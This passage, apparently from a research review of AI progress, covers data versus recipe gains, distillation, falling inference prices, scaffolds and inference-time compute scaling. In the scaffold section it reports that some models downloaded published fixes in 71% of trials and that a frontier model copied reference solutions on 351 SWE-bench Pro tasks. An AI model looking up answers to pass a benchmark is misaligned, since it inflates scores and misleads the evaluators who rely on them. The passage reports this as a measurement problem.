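Millidge calls the case for crediting better data "theoretically just vibes" and makes exceptions for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and some newer design changes. Ho, who also credits better data in the Epoch AI review, is not convinced that it accounts for the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic or distilled data and still found very fast progress. Millidge proposed testing the case directly by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

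### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's data, to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best model size for each.

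Patel and Han measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Loss would have been an unfair measure because a model does best on text like its training data. From the benchmark scores, they calculated how much less compute the newer recipe or data needed to match the older one's score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
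| Better data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Better recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both, measured together | 1.57× | about 15× |

Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two separate gains.

The combined gain is surprisingly small. It would be 44× if the separate gains multiplied, but the interval for the combined rate, 1.49× to 1.65× a year, compounds to only 11× to 20×. Yet Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. At 3.16×10¹⁸ FLOP, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations.

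Both results can be true, because the first concerns compute at one level of performance and the second concerns points at one level of compute. In an invented example where a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, gains of 12× and 3.7× are equivalent to 5.4 and 2.8 points, or 8.2 together. Converting this total back into compute means shrinking the newest model until its score falls to the 2019 level. The combined gain is 44× if the model loses 5 points for every tenfold cut in compute, but only 15× if it loses 7 because the new methods help less in tiny runs. Alternatively, the newest recipe and the newest data may overlap in what they improve. The remaining 12% of the variation could include such overlap, but with one run per combination it is hard to distinguish from noise.

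How much of the gain is attributed to better data and how much to the better recipe depends on which change comes first. Better data gives 12× if it comes first but about 4× after the recipe has improved. The better recipe gives 3.7× if it comes first and about 1.25× after the data has improved. Better data contributes more in either order, though the margin is uncertain.

The largest runs used about a hundred-millionth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less in large models, which fits the results on filtering. They also argue that better recipes have mainly helped by making large runs possible, since they prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure. The results also depend on the benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, computer code and medical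 papers, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests little of what models learn from those sources. The experiment did not cover synthetic text, expert demonstrations or anything after pre-training, where much of the recent spending on data has gone.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In ordinary pre-training, the model learns from the one token that came next. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. The student's loss at each position is

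$$-\sum_{a} p_{\text{teacher}}(a)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(a)$$

where the sum runs over all tokens a. After "She poured a cup of", the actual text might continue with "tea", while the teacher also shows that "coffee" was nearly as likely and "gravel" was not. Developers also use the word more loosely for training a student on text that the teacher has written.

How much compute distillation saves depends on whether the total includes the teacher and how many students share it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the student is counted. But training both models took 103% of the compute needed for the teacher alone, so there was no overall saving. If the same teacher were used to train a hundred such students,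 each student's share of the total would be about 4% of the teacher's compute, restoring most of the efficiency gain.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full account. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter to process a token, it becomes

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

The subscripts S and T stand for the student and the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, teaches a student with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

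| Part of the work | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6×10²² |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2×10²³ |
| Training the teacher | 1.2×10²⁴ |

A database that lists only the student's training would include 4% of the total compute. If an undistilled model needed 6×10²³ FLOP to reach the same score, an observational study using that data would find a tenfold efficiency gain, even though the whole distillation process took 2.4 times as much compute as training the undistilled model.

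Busbridge's team trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation works better than ordinary training. If a developer wants one student and has no teacher, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation gives a lower loss up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student. With enough data, ordinary training matches distillation in every case. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, because its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. The team measured loss on web text, which rarely contains long chains of reasoning, so the results don't settle how useful it is to train a student on a teacher's reasoning.

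Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. A company that can already use a strong model does not have to repeat its training, so the student's training compute alone is a fair guide to how much compute others need to catch up. It is a poor guide to progress at the frontier because, as Ho points out, a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot expect distillation to make another 10²⁵ FLOP model better than the first. Two partial exceptions are that some of Busbridge's student models beat their teachers, and that a teacher that thinks for longer can write better training examples than its usual answers.

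### The falling price of a fixed score

Distillation may matter most for the cost of running models, since a smaller model needs fewer operations per token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked this cost from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, then estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

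The price fell by roughly 5× to 10× a year. To isolate technical progress, the team looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The team then divided out the improvement in hardware.

| | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly fall in price | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Extra fall among closed models, attributed to competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
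| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Remainder, called algorithmic | 3.2× | 3.3× |

*The Price of Progress* notes that the remainder includes better data and distillation as well as better algorithms. Its size is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8× on GPQA Diamond, and depends on which models are included. Across all the open-weight models, including those that were never the best value, the hardware-adjusted price of a given GPQA score did not fall. The team explains this by saying that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed.

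Matching last year's performance has become cheaper, but the cost of running the record-holding model on these benchmarks rose between 3× and 18× a year, because the newest models are larger or write much longer answers.

Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason for the 3×. A commenter objected that distillation should give a single gain when developers first adopt it, and that small models would then improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that improvement at that rate is enough to keep prices falling. If a developer can distil an older Claude Opus model into a 100-billion-parameter model, and a newer one into a 40-billion-parameter model that gets the same score, reaching that score takes 2.5 times less compute per token. The commenter largely accepted this.

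Distillation is a plausible explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the fall in running costs it accounts for. Mixtures of experts also reduce the cost per token, and *The Price of Progress* found them among the best-value open models at most levels of performance. Distillation's share matters for Tadepalli's forecast, which treats the similar rates of progress in training and running models as two measurements that agree. If Byrnes is right, the similarity is largely a coincidence, and running costs will keep falling at this rate only while developers keep training better teacher models.

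### GPT-2 for $73

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, a small open program for training a chatbot. In January 2026 he used it to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks, in about three hours on eight H100 chips. According to Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), this cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

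Byrnes offered a rough guess at where the reduction came from:

| Source | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Running the same operations more efficiently | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Byrnes chose the factors so that they multiply to 600. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, and Byrnes did not check the others in detail. The guess for data is based on the change from the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2 to FineWeb-Edu, whose educational pages suit the knowledge and reasoning questions in CORE. Patel and Han's 12× for data and 3.7× for recipes are not far from Byrnes's 8× and 5×, but Patel and Han's combined gain is 15×, well below the 40× product of Byrnes's two figures.

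Counting operations gives another check. A copy of nanochat's leaderboard lists 4.33×10¹⁹ FLOP for the run, while the estimate for GPT-2 cited earlier is 4×10²¹. On those figures, nanochat used about 92 times fewer operations, and each cost about 6.4 times less. Cheaper hardware would then explain almost all of the fall in cost per operation, and algorithms and data together would account for the 92×. But OpenAI never published GPT-2's training compute. If it was half the estimate, nanochat used 46 times fewer operations at 13 times less per operation, close to Byrnes's split of 40× and 15×.

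## Prompts, tools and scaffolds added to a finished model

Developers and their customers can get more out of a finished model by changing its prompts, tools or scaffold, or by fine-tuning it briefly. In 2023, many of these techniques seemed to improve a model as much as training it with at least ten times the compute. By 2026, developers were training much of the behaviour these techniques produced into the models themselves. Swapping one good scaffold for another then usually changed a coding score by only a few points, although the gaps were still much larger on some tasks.

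### How each technique works

The simplest technique is to change the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question to show the model the kind of task and the form the answer should take. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can do a long calculation in stages.

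Tools do work that the model does badly. The model writes a request, such as a sum for a calculator, and a program runs it and inserts the result into the text. Some models need fine-tuning to learn this. Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the model's pre-training compute.

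A coding scaffold gives the model a task, runs the command it writes, adds the output to the conversation and prompts it for the next command. More elaborate scaffolds keep a to-do list, summarise old parts of the conversation, or give pieces of the work to separate copies of the model (subagents). *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why scaffolds help. A model that can carry out every step of a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure at once, so the scaffold stores the intermediate results and calls the model again for each step.

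Another approach is to have the model produce several answers and then choose one. This may be the most common answer, or the one that a second model, called a verifier, rates highest.

Fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen dataset does change the parameters. Google made Minerva, for example, by training its PaLM language model further on scientific text. Standard text-cleaning programs removed mathematical symbols, so Minerva's developers wrote a procedure that kept them.

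### What the techniques were worth in 2023

Davidson and colleagues compared fourteen such techniques using the compute-equivalent gain. They also estimated the compute needed for any fine-tuning and the extra compute each technique uses per answer.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | none | 5× to 50× |
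| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on a coding test | none | 80× |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1× |

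Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, though Minerva was an exception. Techniques that need no upfront compute tend to use more compute per answer. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on the coding test, but it used about 80 times as much compute per problem as without the scaffold.

Many of the figures are lower bounds, including the one for few-shot prompting. On the language tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model given some solved examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without examples, which had used 26 times as much training compute. OpenAI had no larger GPT-3 model to compare, so few-shot prompting could be equivalent to much more than a 26-fold increase in compute.

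Other errors make the gains look too large. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, so comparing it with a smaller model that used chain-of-thought prompting overstated the gain from prompting. Davidson's team repeated the calculation with newer models and found smaller gains. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique does best.

Some of the gains were also very narrow. Toolformer was no better at translation, even though it could use a translation tool. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gained more than 3,900× when people rated how well it followed instructions, but nothing on many standard language benchmarks. The ratings test measured what InstructGPT's training had rewarded, because OpenAI had trained it on similar ratings.

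The gains can't be multiplied together either, because techniques often fix the same mistakes. If a calculator prevents an arithmetic slip, a verifier no longer needs to catch it. Multiplying the smallest figures in each row of the table gives about 470,000×. A gain that large would make GPT-2 match a model trained with twice the compute of GPT-6 Astra, which is absurd. On one set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning Minerva gave a gain of about 5×, and adding a majority vote raised it only to 6×. On a harder set, the same estimation method gave 1,700× for fine-tuning and 1.2 million× with the majority vote added, and Davidson's team considered some of these figures implausibly high.

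In a follow-up for SaferAI, a risk assessment group, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast such gains grow. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that researchers first needed experiments on how techniques combine.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In a March 2024 experiment, METR combined techniques by adding them to GPT-4 in sequence. OpenAI's post-training accounted for most of the improvement, raising the success rate from 5% (±2) to 30% (±6). METR reports this gain as 26 points, presumably calculated before rounding. Switching METR's best scaffold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 produced a comparable gain.

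METR then tried to improve on the minimal scaffold by adopting OpenAI's format for tool calls and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked the best. Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular, more elaborate open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than the minimal one with the same model.

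METR might have achieved more with more effort, since it fine-tuned GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and did not train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. But it had picked some tasks because a similar agent sometimes succeeded at them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

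The result helps explain why the gains in Davidson's survey are so large. Most of the techniques in the survey were applied to models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which had little or no post-training. Once a model follows instructions and uses tools reliably, a better prompt or scaffold has less to correct.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Companies now sell scaffolds as products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and some published comparisons suggest that the choice of scaffold greatly affects a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on a similar benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15%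 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for these commercial scaffolds over the two general ones METR normally uses. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results, while in Triframe several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. METR reran its tasks in the commercial scaffolds, then resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

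METR checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling its token budget barely changed the result. The commercial scaffolds may suit ordinary use better than METR's tests, in which no person is present. For example, GPT-5 ended many runs in Codex with a short report offering the user further help, although there was no user. METR also noted that its adaptations of the two products were still rough.

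A more basic problem with most comparisons of scaffolds is that an agent's score changes from run to run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used repeat runs as a control when testing seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source product) and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun of the same scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

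Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was better than another on these tasks. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks, on which Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, passed 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

The exceptions occurred with particular pairings of model and scaffold. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not let the model continue when an answer reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set. Cost varied more than accuracy, with one model costing three to four times as much per task in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest.

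Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a similar result on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. They tested three models with three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved the weakest model's score by 7.5 points and the other two models' scores by less than 2. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, and the model explained 2.7%. However, most of the scores were above 90%, which left little room for a scaffold to make a difference.

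These results don't rule out the larger published gaps, but a large gap can arise in several ways without a better scaffold. Liu and Han cite research finding that ten runs of an unchanged agent can differ by up to 6 points. They also describe a scaffold that scored 19.1% when minimally connected to a benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected.

Web access can also let an agent look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of trials, so they discarded those runs and cut off the network. Dan's team found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution in 351 tasks on the original SWE-bench Pro. After they blocked the site it had copied from, only 237 of those tasks still counted as solved. A scaffold with better web tools could therefore score higher without making the model any better at programming.

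### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

On familiar software repair tasks, the strongest models seem to benefit less from a complicated scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in OpenCode and the simpler mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points with an early Qwen model to 2.7 with the latest. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. Perhaps a complicated scaffold helps most when a model is strong enough to use it but still too weak to do without it.

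On ProgramBench, by contrast, where the model has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.3. Hu's team suggest that repair tasks follow a fairly fixed routine that developers may have trained their models on, while building a program requires much more planning.

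To find out which parts of a scaffold helped on ProgramBench, they added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time.

| Addition to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Automatic shortening of the conversation | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

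General-purpose subagents also lowered the scores. The useful additions seem to have helped the model investigate sensibly before it wrote code. On one task, the model in mini-SWE-agent ran 133 small experiments on the existing program and then passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it ran 43 and passed 68%. On another task, it ran 3 experiments and passed 62% of the tests in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 45 experiments and 75% with the full scaffold.

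*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest gap between scaffolds in a recent controlled study. GAIA is a set of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published predictions in advance, including that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds shrank within Anthropic's family, from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest, Claude Opus 4.7. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

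That 28-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. It leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison mixes the effect of the tools with that of the loop. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than it normally is. Liu and Han found some sign of this with one small Qwen model, which lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent when it ran without reasoning but none in the two more elaborate scaffolds.

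Whether stronger models appear less sensitive to their scaffold can depend on how their work is scored. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds. With a looser pass mark, stronger models' scores varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73 between model strength and variation). When only fully correct work counted, the correlation almost disappeared (+0.16).

Scaffolds can still improve accuracy a lot compared with a single direct answer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), automatically built scaffolds raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to about 76%. With the best of them, the small model beat the larger GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks, but GPT-5.4 had no scaffold, so the result doesn't show that the small model would win if both had one.

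For coding agents, much of what a scaffold once supplied now seems to be in the model. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and also tried a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the hard set. But training can tie a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 pairings of model and scaffold and found that the best pairing depended on the task and that a developer's own scaffold was not always the best for its model. It ran each task only once, though, so some differences may be noise.

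### Inference, systems and asset gains

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI governance, divides improvements that do not come from a better base model or standard post-training into three kinds. Inference gain comes from spending more compute when the model answers. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from something the developer does not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, the 26 points from OpenAI's post-training would count as an improvement in the model, and most of the 8 points from METR's own work would count as systems gain.

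Systems and inference gains overlap. A scaffold that proposes eight actions and picks one also uses more compute, which may account for some of its benefit. Hu's full set of components is a better example of a systems gain, since it added 7.4 points for Qwen while increasing the text the model had to read by only 16%. Testers may miss both kinds of gain. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its simple scaffold and limit of 2.5 million tokens understate what models can do.

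Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to help less as models improve, and complex systems to help more. Hu's results fit that view, although they come from two model families. Goemans and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, as an example of a complex system. They describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown, exploitable security flaw.

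Asset gains are the hardest to estimate, because outsiders cannot test a model with classified data. Goemans and colleagues argue that the gains could be large, citing Davidson's survey, in which some specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. But the survey's figures that large come from ratings of how well a model followed instructions and from uncertain extrapolations on mathematics tests, which are poor evidence of what a secret dataset on weapons or pathogens would add.

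## Spending more compute when the model answers

A model often does better on a task when it can use more compute, even with a simple scaffold. It can make one long attempt, reasoning further, testing ideas and correcting mistakes, or it can make many separate attempts and have a person or program choose among the results.

### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a particular problem, and its attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

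$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63% and three hundred give 95%. A tester who tried the problem once would almost always record a failure.

The formula applies to a single problem and gives too high a result when applied to a benchmark's average score. If a model solves half the problems 2% of the time and the other half never, its average is 1%. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve about 43% of them, and no number of attempts could solve more than 50%.

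Repeated attempts are useful only if the correct answer can be identified. Picking one of the hundred answers at random brings the success rate back to 1%, and a majority vote usually fails if the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one. If p is 1% and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, only about half of the answers it accepts are correct. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, that share falls to 17%. Repeated attempts therefore work best in formal mathematics and programming, where a program can check a proof or run tests.

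METR's (2026) review of ways to measure capability quotes a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which models made many attempts at each problem. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. But majority voting and learned graders, which are used to choose one answer from the attempts, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

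### How scores rise with the budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested recent models with unusually large token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The models could keep submitting new answers, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

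| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
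| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased. McFadyen's team describe both TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budget, but they raised TerminalBench's budget by only 37%. Relative to that increase, TerminalBench scores rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving when they reached the budget limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

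These scores also assume that somebody can spot the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model received no feedback. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Such feedback is realistic for code that a program can test, but less so for open questions that only an expert can judge.

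Large token budgets also help in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on AISI's tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the main expense is repeating runs across many tasks.

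AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar trend on two simulated networks, with no plateau. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a test network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model succeeded on it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI calculates a time horizon for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, that horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the time horizon doubled in a little under two thirds of the time it took at the smaller one.

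Part of this difference may come from how AISI measured it. The testers ran models with a large token limit and checked what they had solved at each point along the way. A model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked differently. Ryan Greenblatt raises the same objection to METR's cost curves in a discussion of inference scaling, arguing that stopping a run early probably understates what a model can do on a small budget. If so, this method overstates the gain from a larger budget.

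Laboratories also publish curves of this kind. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, OpenAI's 2024 results for o1 showed how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, changed with the compute used in post-training and inference. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute. Once a model has made such a discovery, its capability is more naturally measured by its probability of success at a stated compute budget than by whether it can solve the problem at all.

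### Where more compute stops helping

More tokens help only if the model can do something useful with them. On HealthBench, all six models in McFadyen's study stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of failed runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak or absent.

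Increasing the budget can also become poor value while it still improves results. AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It fell at first as the budget grew, because very short runs rarely succeeded, then rose as more tokens went into runs that had already gone wrong.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget. They counted a problem as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

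| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Part of the large gain on HealthBench may be luck. For this comparison, the team counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38, and ten attempts give a model ten chances to exceed that score. The three benchmarks with smaller gains involve long tasks that require tools, so a tenth of the budget is often too little for one attempt. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt.

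In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found diminishing returns in every half-year group of models examined. Newer models generally kept improving up to larger token budgets, but the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend across groups. This evidence is weaker than AISI's because each curve joins the best scores at each token level, and those scores come from different models. A curve can therefore flatten because the models that generate the most tokens are weaker, even if each model would improve with a larger budget.

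### What reasoning models gained

Reasoning models can make better use of long attempts because developers have trained them to. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much this training helped in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which was probably its starting point.

They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. From the curve, they calculated o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. In its simplest form, the curve is

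$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log_{10} C)}}$$

where s is the score, C is pre-training compute, and a and b are constants. The compute-equivalent gain from raising the score from s₀ to s₁ is then

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\left[\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} - \ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\right]/b}$$

If b is 1.5, raising a score from 50% to 80% is equivalent to using 8.4 times the compute, and raising it from 50% to 90% is equivalent to using 29 times. A small error in a score near the top of a benchmark can therefore greatly change the estimate of equivalent compute.

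The gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond's science questions was about 9×. Ho and Berg also used two mathematics benchmarks and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. They thought the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg split its gain between reasoning training and longer thinking. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so each would account for a factor of about 3.2 in a 10× gain. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers.

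The gain depends heavily on the benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on a mock version of AIME as on GPQA. Reasoning models did better on most benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection but showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Developers can more easily train models on tasks with checkable answers, and benchmarks contain many such tasks, so an average across benchmarks probably overstates the gain in ordinary work.

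Ho and Berg were also unsure which older model each reasoning model came from. Their curve attributes all the improvement among earlier models to compute, although better methods helped too, so it overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning.

### Exchanging training compute for compute per answer

If more thinking can match the effect of a larger training run, a developer can save on training and pay more for each answer. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) estimated the exchange rates before reasoning models existed:

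| Task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or skills | 10× to 100× | about 10× |
| Tasks that involve a chain of reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100× to 1,000× | about 100× |
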